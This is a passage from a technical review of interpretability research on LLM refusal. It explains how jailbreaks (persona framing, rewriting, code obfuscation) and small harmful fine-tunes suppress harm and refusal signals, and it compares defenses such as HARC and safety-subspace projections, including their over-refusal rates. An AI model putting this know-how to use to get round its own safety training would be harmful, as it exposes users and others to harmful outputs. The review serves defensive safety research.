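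The experiments by Arditi and colleagues therefore fit both views. Removing their refusal direction left most test scores nearly unchanged, so it can be edited almost in isolation. But the experiments all used finished models, so they couldn't show whether the same direction would still control refusal after more training.

The conflict with Jain and colleagues is also smaller than it looks, because the two teams used different baselines. Jain and colleagues compared safety fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning of the same small model, and found that the safety update lay further outside the outputs of the old weights. This shows that the two kinds of training differed in that model, but not that ordinary training would leave the new directions unchanged, which is what Ponkshe and colleagues asked.

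Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates with random subspaces and with each other. Random subspaces are an easy baseline to beat, because any two updates to the same trained matrix may share some structure. The ranking of the pairs by overlap is more informative, but for the chat models it doesn't separate the effect of an update's purpose from the effect of its training history. The harmful and mathematical updates both started from the chat model and used the same settings, while the update they were compared with came from a company's entire post-training, which also taught the model to follow instructions.

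Their own safety-tuned models avoid part of this problem, but they were hardly safe. Safety tuning lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness rating from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scored 1.74. Since the training started from a pretrained model, much of what the models learned may have been how to answer questions. This could also explain why the update resembled the update from training on mathematics. A sharper test would start from an instruction-tuned model, as Jain and colleagues did, train it to refuse reliably, and then compare both the input and output directions of the updates.

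### Shielding harmful prompts from later training

Ponkshe and colleagues predicted that projection-based defenses would be unlikely to reduce harm without a comparable loss of useful abilities. Several later methods have reduced harm with a smaller loss, mostly by protecting the input directions that harmful prompts activate.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, run a few hundred harmful prompts through a safety-tuned model and record the vectors x that enter each weight matrix. They then build a projection N that removes the directions these vectors use, and allow later training to add only updates of the form ΔN. For the recorded prompts,

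(W + ΔN)x = Wx

because Nx is zero. Later training can change Δ as much as it likes without changing what the matrix does to those prompts. The null-space method described earlier restricts safety training so that it leaves ordinary inputs alone, and this one restricts ordinary training so that it leaves harmful inputs alone.

The protected directions don't have to be exclusive to safety. In the worked example, protecting the unsafe input (0.6, 0.8) leaves the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) free. The safe input (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 along the protected direction, so the two inputs share that direction. But it also has a component of 0.8 along the free direction, so later training can still change the model's answer to the safe input.

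Three methods from 2026 protect the model in other ways:

- Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, combine a similar projection with a penalty on changes in the activations of harmful prompts. They cite Ponkshe and colleagues as a reason not to rely on weights alone.
- Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, accept that safety is spread across the original weights. They rewrite each matrix in coordinates based on the activations of harmful prompts and their refusals, then freeze the 10% of coefficients that matter most for refusing.
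- Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, leave the weights unchanged and learn small edits to the activations. A penalty discourages edits within a refusal cone, the kind of region that Wollschläger and colleagues described.

The table compares each method with unprotected fine-tuning. The training data and tests of harm differ between rows, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods.

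| Method | Model | Harmful replies, unprotected → protected | Task accuracy, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2 7B Chat | 40.5% → 2.4% | 67.5% → 69.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | 66.0% → 9.8% | 87.2% → 87.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2 7B Chat | 20.8% → 6.9% | 41.2% → 39.0% |
| Asif and Amiri | Llama-3.1 8B | 70.5% → 0.9% | 76.0% → 67.0% |

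The first two rows average results over sentiment, news and mathematics tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on mathematics data with different shares of harmful examples. The method lowered the share of harmful replies from 8.8% to 2.8% when the data contained no harmful examples, and from 60.0% to 2.4% when 20% of the examples were harmful.

The projection accounted for most of the reduction in harmful replies. After training on mathematics data with 10% harmful examples, the full method produced 3.6% harmful replies, compared with 52.0% without the projection and 56.0% with no protection. The choice of harmful prompt collection made little difference, provided it had more than about 200 prompts. These comparisons show that the projection protects refusal, but a projection built from harmless prompts would better test whether it needs anything specific to harm, since it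 might work partly by limiting how far the model can change.

Peng and colleagues give a mathematical reason for constraining both weights and activations. If training changes a matrix by ΔW and its input by Δh, the change in its output, before any nonlinearity, is approximately

W₀Δh + ΔWh₀

where W₀ and h₀ are the original matrix and input. A projection makes the second term small for the harmful prompts used to build it, but the first can still be large if other parts of the model change the input. The argument depends on leaving some of the model unprotected. If every part kept its output exactly the same for a given prompt, Δh would be zero throughout. In practice the protection is partial and approximate, and in their experiments the combination worked better than either constraint alone.

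Kim and colleagues' main idea is to change coordinates, but in one test this helped less than their argument suggests. In Llama-2 7B Chat, freezing the most important weights in the original coordinates lowered attack success from 20.8% to 9.2%. Using the new coordinates lowered it further, to 6.9%, but also lowered accuracy from 40.4% to 39.0%. The new coordinates helped much more in a Llama-2 7B model with separate safety tuning, where freezing 10% of the weights left attack success at 34.0% in the original coordinates and 14.7% in the new ones.

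In the chat model, freezing 1% of the coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%. Safety might be concentrated in that 1%, or training in the new coordinates might itself weaken refusals less. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen could distinguish these explanations.

Asif and Amiri report the largest loss of accuracy, nine points on GSM8K, after training on ten harmful examples. Some of this loss could come from the training method rather than from entanglement, because the unprotected model used low-rank adaptation of the weights while the protected one used edits to activations.

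These methods count against Ponkshe and colleagues' practical prediction, but not against their main finding. A defense works if the model can learn the new task in the unprotected directions, even if the protected ones also serve other purposes. Large models have many directions to spare. Ponkshe and colleagues also removed directions from a weight change after training had finished, when useful learning might already depend on them. The later methods apply their constraints during training, so the model can learn the task another way.

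Protecting the safety subspaces may reduce task performance more in other kinds of training. Most of the tasks tested are narrow, and a task whose inputs resemble harmful requests, such as answering legitimate questions about dangerous chemicals, would be harder to learn without changing those subspaces.

### Refusals that compliance overrides

Entanglement suggests that ordinary training might disrupt refusal without erasing it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report evidence for this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained Llama-3.1 8B Instruct further on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. It then answered none of the harmful requests in their test. After they fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless instructions, it answered 59.6% of the harmful test requests.

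To see what had changed, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers. It gives a rough reading of which token the model would produce if it stopped there. At each layer, they subtracted the highest score for a token that begins a compliant reply from the highest score for one that begins a refusal:

margin = refusal score − compliance score

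Before the harmless training, the margin became positive near the output. After it, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. A hypothetical model might start with a refusal score of 12 and a compliance score of 9, for a margin of 3. If training raises the compliance score to 14 and leaves the refusal score unchanged, the margin becomes −2 and the model answers.

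Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the model before the harmless training into the model after it. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original margin, and copying in the other direction made the margin negative. They conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the lost refusals.

This conclusion goes too far. Only a normalization step and the output matrix come between the final activation and the margin. Copying that activation also copies what earlier layers contributed to it, so the copy would restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage had occurred. Copying only what the last layer adds would be a fairer test of that layer's role.

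The model's easy recovery is better evidence that something from safety training survived. After training on 100 harmless instructions, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero. Starting each reply with a refusal phrase, with no further training, lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. The refusal phrase result is weaker evidence than the ten examples, because Qi and colleagues found that similar openings also made a pretrained model much safer, although it had never learned to refuse.

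Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly small weight changes affect the probability of the right answer. Averaged over the matrices they examined, a single direction accounted for 49% of this sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. In the last block's MLP output matrix, harmless training raised the peak sensitivity 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. These figures suggest that refusal depends on fewer directions than answering science questions does, though much of the difference could arise because refusals are more alike than answers about science. The figures don't show that those directions serve refusal alone. Guo and colleagues cite Ponkshe and colleagues among studies showing that safety has its own low-dimensional subspace, but Ponkshe and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite.

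Training on the 100 harmless instructions also damaged Llama's other abilities, lowering its MMLU score from 63.1% to 47.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Qwen2.5 7B is a clearer case of refusal breaking before other abilities. After the same training, it answered 67.5% of the harmful requests, while its MMLU score fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%.

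## Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse as separate signals

A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. An attack may therefore look harmful by one internal measure and safe by another, so whether it resembles a safe request can depend on the measure. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in chat versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2. They found the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction a few tokens later, where the model is about to reply.

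### Two positions in the prompt

Chat software surrounds each message with template tokens, which mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The template tokens after the instruction contain no information about the request, but when Zhao and colleagues removed them, the models refused harmful requests significantly less often. The decision to refuse may therefore form at these tokens.

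Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the instruction's last token with those at the prompt's last token to find out what the models represent at each position. Ordinary examples can't separate harm from refusal, because the models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The researchers therefore looked at the models' mistakes on requests without jailbreaks.

| Mistake | At the instruction's last token | At the prompt's last token |
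|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

At the first position, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, by how the model responded. Of the nearby tokens the researchers tried, only the instruction's last token showed clustering by harmfulness in all the models.

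This affects how to interpret Jain and colleagues' result, because they measured activations where their small model was about to begin its answer. In a full-size model, the activations at that point would probably look safe during a successful attack, even if the model had represented the harm a few tokens earlier. The small model could hardly have shown this difference, because it had no representation of harm before safety fine-tuning.

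The grouping alone doesn't prove that there are two signals, because both positions might represent harm, with the model misjudging some requests by the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues raised this objection and tested it by changing the activations.

### Reversing the meaning of yes and no

The harmfulness direction is the usual difference of averages, taken at the instruction's last token. In Llama-2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. But adding either direction to a harmless request makes the models refuse, so counting refusals can't show that the directions represent different things.

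Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that detects harm should then answer "Certainly", even though it would normally refuse a harmful request.

| Request | Answer without intervention | Intervention | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Add harmfulness direction | "Certainly" |
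| Harmless | "No" | Add refusal direction | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtract harmfulness direction | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Add refusal direction | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction produces a refusal in one setting and "Certainly" in the other. This is persuasive evidence that the direction represents harm rather than merely favoring certain words.

The refusal direction is harder to interpret. It produced "No" even for harmful requests, where "No" is the wrong answer, so it seems to make negative words more likely. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, but a push towards "No" would hide any change. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, one of the researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test was the rate of answering "No", and suggested that the direction might produce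 refusal words directly, without representing a decision to decline.

A later attempt to repeat the test had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5 14B. It initially reversed 23% of the answers from Llama-3.1 8B, but in a run that matched the strength of the intervention to that of a random direction, it reversed none of Llama's answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe".

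Reblitz-Richardson also found separate signals in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The average harmful and harmless prompts were five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction, which had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction taken later in the prompt. But whether harm and refusal look separate can depend on where a researcher measures each one. The similarity was 0.98 when both directions were taken at the end of the instruction, where they came from overlapping sets of prompts, and 0.49 when the refusal direction was taken during the model's reasoning.

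### Harm signals that survive a jailbreak

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harm signal stayed high for some of them. They used this finding to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by whether the model's activation at the instruction's last token is closer to its activations for harmful or harmless examples. On successful jailbreaks of Qwen2 that used persuasion, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

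*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* provides a more controlled comparison. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then places both in the same role-play text. At each position, the researchers subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. They called the result r without role play and δ with it, and scored how much of the original difference survived:

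score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong along its original direction as it was without role play. If r is (0, 4) and δ is (1, 3), the score is 12/16, or 0.75. If δ shrinks to (1, 0.5), the score is 2/16, or 0.125.

In the late layers of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, when role play overturned a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the reply began. When the models still refused under role play, the score where the reply began was 0.26 to 0.30. The role-play prompts for Llama and Qwen also lacked a short system message that the plain prompts had, which could have contributed to this pattern. However, Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition.

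Changing activations at the start of the reply could raise or lower refusal. Restoring the lost difference raised refusals to 100% in the best settings, though the researchers had computed the change from the same requests they used to test it. In separate tests on new requests, reversing the fictional scenario's average effect on these activations reduced harmful compliance, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. These edits didn't restore the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

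A narrower intervention in Llama-3.1 8B replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with the outputs those heads produced when the fictional scenario was removed from the prompt. This lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 points. The effect plausibly occurs in attention, because attention moves information from the request to the tokens where the reply begins.

### Three patterns among successful attacks

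In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) plotted attacks with the harm signal on one axis and the refusal signal on the other. They computed a direction for each signal in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Like Zhao and colleagues, they took the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction at the template tokens after it.

In Llama, the two directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers, roughly 20 to 28. In Qwen, their cosine similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rises sharply only at the last layer. Close alignment in the middle layers is therefore not a general stage in how models process requests.

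The researchers then projected three kinds of successful attack onto the directions. At layer 27 of Llama, each kind produced a different pattern:

| Type of prompt | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | Both high |
| Persona framing | High | Low | Both high |
| Rewriting by another model | Below zero | Active | Both high |
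| Code obfuscation | Low | Low | Both moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Both low |

Only code obfuscation, a case of mismatched generalization, resembles safe data on both the harm and refusal axes. Persona framing, a case of competing objectives, lowers the refusal signal but leaves the harm signal in place. The two classes of jailbreak that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described from model behavior may therefore tend to defeat safety training at different points inside the model, although one attack of each class isn't enough to establish that.

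The patterns are less distinct in Qwen. Code obfuscation again overlaps with harmless prompts, but persona framing and rewriting have moderate to high signals on both axes. The harmful and harmless prompts used to compute the directions came from very different collections, one of short harmful commands and the other of general conversations. Some of the "harm" signal could therefore be a difference in style, and a prompt written as code resembles neither collection.

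### When the refusal signal is active but the model answers

Chua and colleagues list among their main contributions the finding that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with their measurements on Llama, where successful rewriting attacks activate that direction. In the abstract, they claim more cautiously that attacks suppress either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction.

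Even the careful version of the claim doesn't explain why the model answers. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding only the refusal direction, so a strong refusal signal should be enough to cause refusal without a harm signal.

The signal may have been too weak. As with harmful requests in Swahili, it could be well above its level for harmless requests and still be below the model's threshold for refusing. Chua and colleagues don't report where that threshold lies.

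Alternatively, the direction might capture sensitive subject matter as well as refusal, since the harmful and harmless prompts differ in both. A rewritten request would keep some of that signal because its subject is the same. Comparing successful rewrites with ones the model refused would help distinguish these explanations.

The negative harm signal is also odd because it places rewritten requests further from harm than harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues attribute this to wording that resembles educational or safety-conscious text. If they are right, the harmfulness direction responds partly to tone, and an attack can lower the harm signal by changing the tone of a request.

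### Registering harm during the reply

Chua and colleagues also looked for both signals while the model was replying. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: harmless answers, refusals and harmful answers. To get harmful answers to plain requests, they removed the refusal direction. They then computed two new directions:

reply harm direction = (average harmful answer) − (average harmless answer)

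reply refusal direction = (average refusal) − (average harmful answer)

Along these directions, replies to requests that used persona framing or rewriting were close to replies to plain harmful requests. Replies to requests that used code obfuscation formed a separate group with weaker signals. The rewritten requests themselves produced little harm signal, but one appeared while the model was writing its answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that this signal comes too late to redirect a reply the model has already started.

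The plot may make this recovery look stronger than it is. For each type of prompt, the researchers plotted the token at which its signals peaked, so the plot shows that the signals appear at some point, but not whether they persist. The reply also contains harmful text by then, so some of the signal may reflect that text, as it would if the model were reading someone else's writing. In Qwen, the two reply directions have a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, so harm and refusal are much less separate there than in Llama, where the similarity is 0.27.

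Other work supports the claim that the harm signal can be read during a reply but doesn't control the reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found that adding a harm signal back makes a model refuse harmless requests too, and that reading the signal is much more precise than adding it. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a monitor that reads the signal caught every attacked harmful prompt in the test and flagged no harmless ones.

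A developer can still use the signal by having other software stop the reply. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) pauses generation at checkpoints and measures how likely the model is to describe its text so far as illegal and unethical. If the check detects harm, the user gets a fixed refusal. The check works best immediately after unsafe content appears and much less well later.

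### Training both signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues designed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), a form of fine-tuning that raises the harm and refusal signals together on harmful inputs. If an attack suppresses one signal, the other should still lead to a refusal.

The method measures each signal as a cosine similarity. For a harmful prompt, p_harm is the similarity between the activation at the instruction's end and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref is the similarity between the activation at the template tokens and the refusal direction. The loss is

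L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target of 0.5. This is a hinge loss, which penalizes a signal only while it is below the target. Suppose a harmful prompt has a harm signal of 0.4 and a refusal signal of −0.1. The loss is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and most of it comes from the missing refusal signal. If training raises the signals to 0.5 and 0.55, the loss is zero and the prompt has no further effect through this term.

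For harmless prompts, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), so training lowers any positive signal. For example, signals of 0.1 and −0.2 give a loss of 0.1. The same pair of losses applies during the reply, using the average activation over the reply's first 32 tokens and the two reply directions.

Two more terms train the model's output. One trains it to write refusals to harmful prompts. The other, with ten times the weight of each other term, penalizes changes in its predictions on harmless conversations. HARC uses low-rank adaptation, with about 1% as many trainable parameters as the full model, and recomputes the directions every 200 steps because training gradually shifts them.

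Chua and colleagues apply the prompt and reply losses only at layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen. They chose layers where harm and refusal are well separated and where each concept has a similar direction in the prompt and the reply.

The name "coupling" overstates what this loss does. The loss adds up each signal's shortfall separately and has no term that compares the two signals, so it doesn't make one depend on the other. They rise together because training raises both on the same prompts. An attack unlike those prompts could still leave one signal high and the other low.

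After training, activations for harmful requests that used persona framing or rewriting moved into the region of plain harmful requests, and the harmfulness and refusal directions became more closely aligned in the trained layers. Activations for requests that used code obfuscation stayed with those for harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the activations being nearly perpendicular to both directions, which they say leaves the loss with almost no gradient. But cosine similarity changes fastest when the activation is perpendicular to the direction, so the gradient with respect to the activation is largest there. A simpler explanation is that the training data apparently contained few harmful requests in this form, so the model didn't learn to respond to them.

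### Results against other defenses

The tests used attacks based on rewriting, persuasion, nested fiction and code obfuscation. A language model judge rated each reply from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call this the attack success rate, but it measures average severity. If every reply got a 3, the score would be 0.5 even though no reply had fully complied.

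HARC lowered the average score from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama (4.67-fold) and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen (4.75-fold). Chua and colleagues compared it with the original model and five other baselines. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same data as HARC without the new losses, and DPO uses a different dataset. Circuit Breakers and RepBend both train the model to change its activations on harmful inputs. CAST leaves the weights unchanged and adds a refusal vector when it detects a harmful request.

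In the table, "harm" is the average attack score. "Over-refusal" is the share of harmless requests a model refuses on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. "Ability" is the average score over five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation.

| Method | Llama: harm | Llama: over-refusal | Llama: ability | Qwen: harm | Qwen: over-refusal | Qwen: ability |
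|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 | 0.632 | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.647 | 0.257 | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.645 | 0.324 | 16.5% | 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.666 | 0.509 | 5.7% | 0.701 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.551 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.559 | 0.589 | 12.6% | 0.698 |
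| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 | 0.133 | 2.6% | 0.717 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 10.0% | 0.660 | 0.260 | 5.7% | 0.711 |

DPO and RepBend had lower harm scores than HARC in Llama. RepBend also had a lower score in Qwen, but it got there by refusing nearly everything. HARC's advantage is that it made attacks much less harmful without making the models refuse more XSTest questions or lowering their average ability. Adding DPO after HARC nearly eliminated harmful replies in Llama but doubled the harm score in Qwen.

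HARC was also trained on more examples than DPO or Circuit Breakers. It ran for 4,000 steps of 24 examples, or 96,000 in total, while DPO used about 3,000 preference pairs and Circuit Breakers used 2,400 examples for Llama and 32,000 for Qwen. Some of HARC's lead over these methods may come from the longer training. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is fairer because both methods used the same data and number of steps.

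Chua and colleagues also removed parts of HARC to see which ones mattered. These scores average only three attacks, leaving out nested fiction.

| Version | Llama: all three | Llama: code obfuscation | Qwen: all three | Qwen: code obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signal trained | 0.233 | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.490 |
| Signals trained in the prompt only | 0.120 | 0.270 | 0.147 | 0.270 |
| Signals trained in the reply only | 0.113 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.330 |
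| Signals trained in both | 0.120 | 0.290 | 0.173 | 0.340 |

Adding training on the signals roughly halved the harm score compared with training on only refusal text and the penalty for changed predictions. This is the best evidence that the signals matter, but a comparison that trained two random directions instead would show whether these particular signals matter.

Training at both positions gave no consistent benefit against attacks. In both models, it did worse on code obfuscation than training at either position alone, even though the reason for including the reply was that code obfuscation hides harm in the prompt. It had the lowest over-refusal rate, but in Llama its 3.5% was only about one question below the 3.9% for training in the prompt only.

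HARC also worked on larger models. The average harm score fell from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama-3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen2.5 72B. Code obfuscation remained the main weakness, with scores of 0.242 for Llama and 0.438 for Qwen. Average ability hardly changed, but over-refusal rose. On CoCoNot, another test with harmless requests, Llama refused 7.4%, up from 2.0%, and Qwen refused 14.8%, up from 2.7%. The smaller models' results on harmless requests therefore only partly held for the larger ones.

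### Attackers who know about the defense

Chua and colleagues tested only existing attacks, not an attacker who knows that HARC trains these two signals and designs prompts to avoid them. They acknowledge that this test is necessary before making strong claims about deployed models. They also left out adversarial suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analyzed them. Persona framing, the clearest example of a high harm signal with a low refusal signal, appears in their analysis of activations but not among the four attacks they used to measure harmful replies.

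An attacker with access to the weights can easily undo HARC. After fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples, the Llama 8B model protected by HARC was as vulnerable as the original. The model protected by Circuit Breakers kept some resistance until about 400 examples. Zhao and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning hardly changes a model's internal harm signal, so the attack on HARC may have broken the link between that signal and refusal without removing the signal. Chua and colleagues did not measure the signals after the attack.

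The link between recognizing harm and refusing may also differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests to OLMo-3 7B, using 42 pairs, to see how the refusal signal changed. Swapping only the harm direction reproduced about a third of the effect of swapping everything, and adding up to 16 directions for broader moral content reproduced no more. In Llama-3.1 8B, swapping the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect, while swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 59%. A defense that raises one harm signal might therefore miss much of what leads a model to refuse, and how much could depend on the model.

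## Why training concentrates refusal in few directions

A model can give much the same refusal to almost any harmful request, while safe requests need different answers. Jain and colleagues used this difference to explain why their safety-tuned model became less sensitive to the details of unsafe inputs. The same difference might also explain why a single direction came to dominate the unsafe cluster, but their experiment can't test this because it used the same null token for every refusal. In August 2026, Labunets worked out how similar refusals could concentrate refusal in this way in a model that refuses in ordinary words, and tested the idea by varying how the refusals begin.

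### The pull of the first token

The matrix that turns a model's final activation into token probabilities contains an output vector for every token. A token's score is the dot product of its output vector with that activation. Supervised refusal training makes the first token of the refusal, r, more probable. Labunets starts from the gradient of the loss on that token, which describes how the loss changes as the final activation changes:

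gradient = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …) − wᵣ

The w's are the output vectors, with wᵣ the one for r, and the p's are the model's current probabilities. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the activation in the opposite direction, towards wᵣ and away from the average of the output vectors weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with output vectors (2, 0) for "I", (0, 2) for "Sorry" and (−1, −1) for "Sure". The model is about to comply and gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the probability-weighted average of the vectors is (−0.6, −0.6). Training on a refusal pushes the activation by the first token's vector minus this average, which is (2.6, 0.6) for "I" and (0.6, 2.6) for "Sorry". If every refusal begins with "I", a request about fraud and a request about weapons get almost the same push.

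### Counting the openings

The variety of the openings has an exact stable rank. Imagine a matrix with one row for each refusal and one column for each token, with a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. No refusal has two first tokens, so the columns are perpendicular and their lengths are the singular values. The column of a token that opens c refusals has length √c. For N refusals, the squared lengths add up to N, and the largest is the count of the commonest opening. Therefore

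stable rank = N / (count of the commonest opening) = 1 / (share of the commonest opening)

For 80 refusals that all begin with "I", the stable rank is 80/80, or 1. With sixteen openings used five times each, it is 80/5, or 16. Rare openings make little difference. If 40 refusals begin with "I" and the other 40 each have a unique opening, there are 41 openings but the stable rank is only 2.

Chat models' refusals have tended to open with the same words. Nearly all the Llama-2 refusals that Qi and colleagues examined started with "I", and a chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its replies to harmful requests with "I am unable". Training data in which the same share of replies had one opening would have a stable rank of at most about 1.03, close to the minimum of 1.

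The pushes vary less than the openings because every push includes the same move away from the model's current prediction. If half the refusals in the three-token example begin with "I" and half with "Sorry", the openings have a stable rank of 2, while the pushes, (2.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 2.6), have a stable rank of about 1.4.

### From the last layer to earlier ones

This derivation covers only the final activation, whereas refusal directions usually work best in the middle layers. Labunets extends it by assuming that the gradients at an earlier layer equal those at the next layer multiplied by a matrix J, which is the same for every prompt. Multiplying by J can raise or lower the stable rank by a factor of at most κ², where κ is J's largest singular value divided by its smallest. When κ is 1, J only rotates and rescales the gradients, so the stable rank stays the same.

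The guarantee weakens quickly over several layers. With κ at 1.5, each layer could change the stable rank by a factor of 2.25, and eight layers could change it by a factor of more than 600. J also varies between prompts, because attention depends on the prompt. Labunets fitted one shared map from layer 15 to layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, using the gradients of 80 prompts. Even on those prompts, the map left about 35% of the squared size of the layer 7 gradients unexplained.

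Gradients also differ from the changes training makes to activations, because training can change an activation only by changing the weights. To measure these changes, Labunets took one tiny training step on a prompt, recorded how its activation changed, and restored the weights before the next prompt.

### Tests on OLMo-2 1B

OLMo-2 1B is an open model with 16 layers and a public checkpoint for each stage of training. On 60 harmful prompts, the pretrained model rarely refused, and removing the usual difference-of-averages direction had almost no effect. After supervised training, the model refused nearly all of the prompts, and removing the direction made it refuse fewer. Removing it had a larger effect after DPO and reinforcement learning, though the direction hardly changed.

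This timing fits the idea that supervised training creates the refusal direction. But removing a direction has little effect on a model that rarely refuses, so the test could have missed a direction already present in the pretrained model. Supervised training also taught the model many things besides refusal.

On average, single training steps towards a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards a harmful answer or random English words moved them the opposite way. The activations of the 60 harmful prompts, measured relative to the harmless average, had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, as did the changes from steps towards refusal.

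The changes from refusal steps only partly matched the refusal activations. At the last layer, they shared more directions with those activations than the changes from other steps did. At layer 7, where removing the refusal direction is most effective, the overlap was lower and depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the target was a refusal. The strongest direction of the changes at that layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

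The low stable rank may not be specific to refusal either. Each harmful activation, measured from the harmless average, includes the difference between the two groups' averages. If that difference is large, whatever its cause, one direction will dominate. Activations for cooking questions, measured from the average for chemistry questions, might also have a low stable rank.

In the next test, Labunets kept the weights and 80 harmful prompts fixed and paired the prompts with refusals whose openings came from pools of 1 to 16. Using more openings raised the stable rank of the gradients at layers 7 through 15. At layer 15 the stable rank soon leveled off because the model's predictions stayed the same, but at layer 7 it was 2.27 times as high on average.

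The activations didn't show this roughly twofold growth. In a related test with different subsets of prompts, the stable rank of the gradients again about doubled from layer 15 to layer 7, but that of the activation changes fell slightly, to 0.83 times its value at layer 15. Subsets whose refusals in the dataset had more varied openings also had refusal activations of higher stable rank, and removing a single direction did less damage. These differences came from the prompts, because all the subsets went through the same model. Requests with differently worded refusals may just be more varied.

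The final experiment avoided this problem by changing only the refusals. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry prompts with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings in nearly equal numbers, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each version, and compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the prompts. Copies trained with more openings had refusal activations of higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed a single direction. The largest drop in refusal rate during training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

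This is the best evidence that varied openings spread refusal over more directions. But the experiment started from a model that already refused harmful requests, often with replies beginning with "I". Training it to refuse chemistry prompts in the same way could reuse the existing mechanism, while other openings might require a new one. A model that learned varied refusals from the start might therefore show a smaller effect. Labunets also didn't test removing several directions at once, which might overcome much of the added resistance.

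### Why the first few tokens get most of the training

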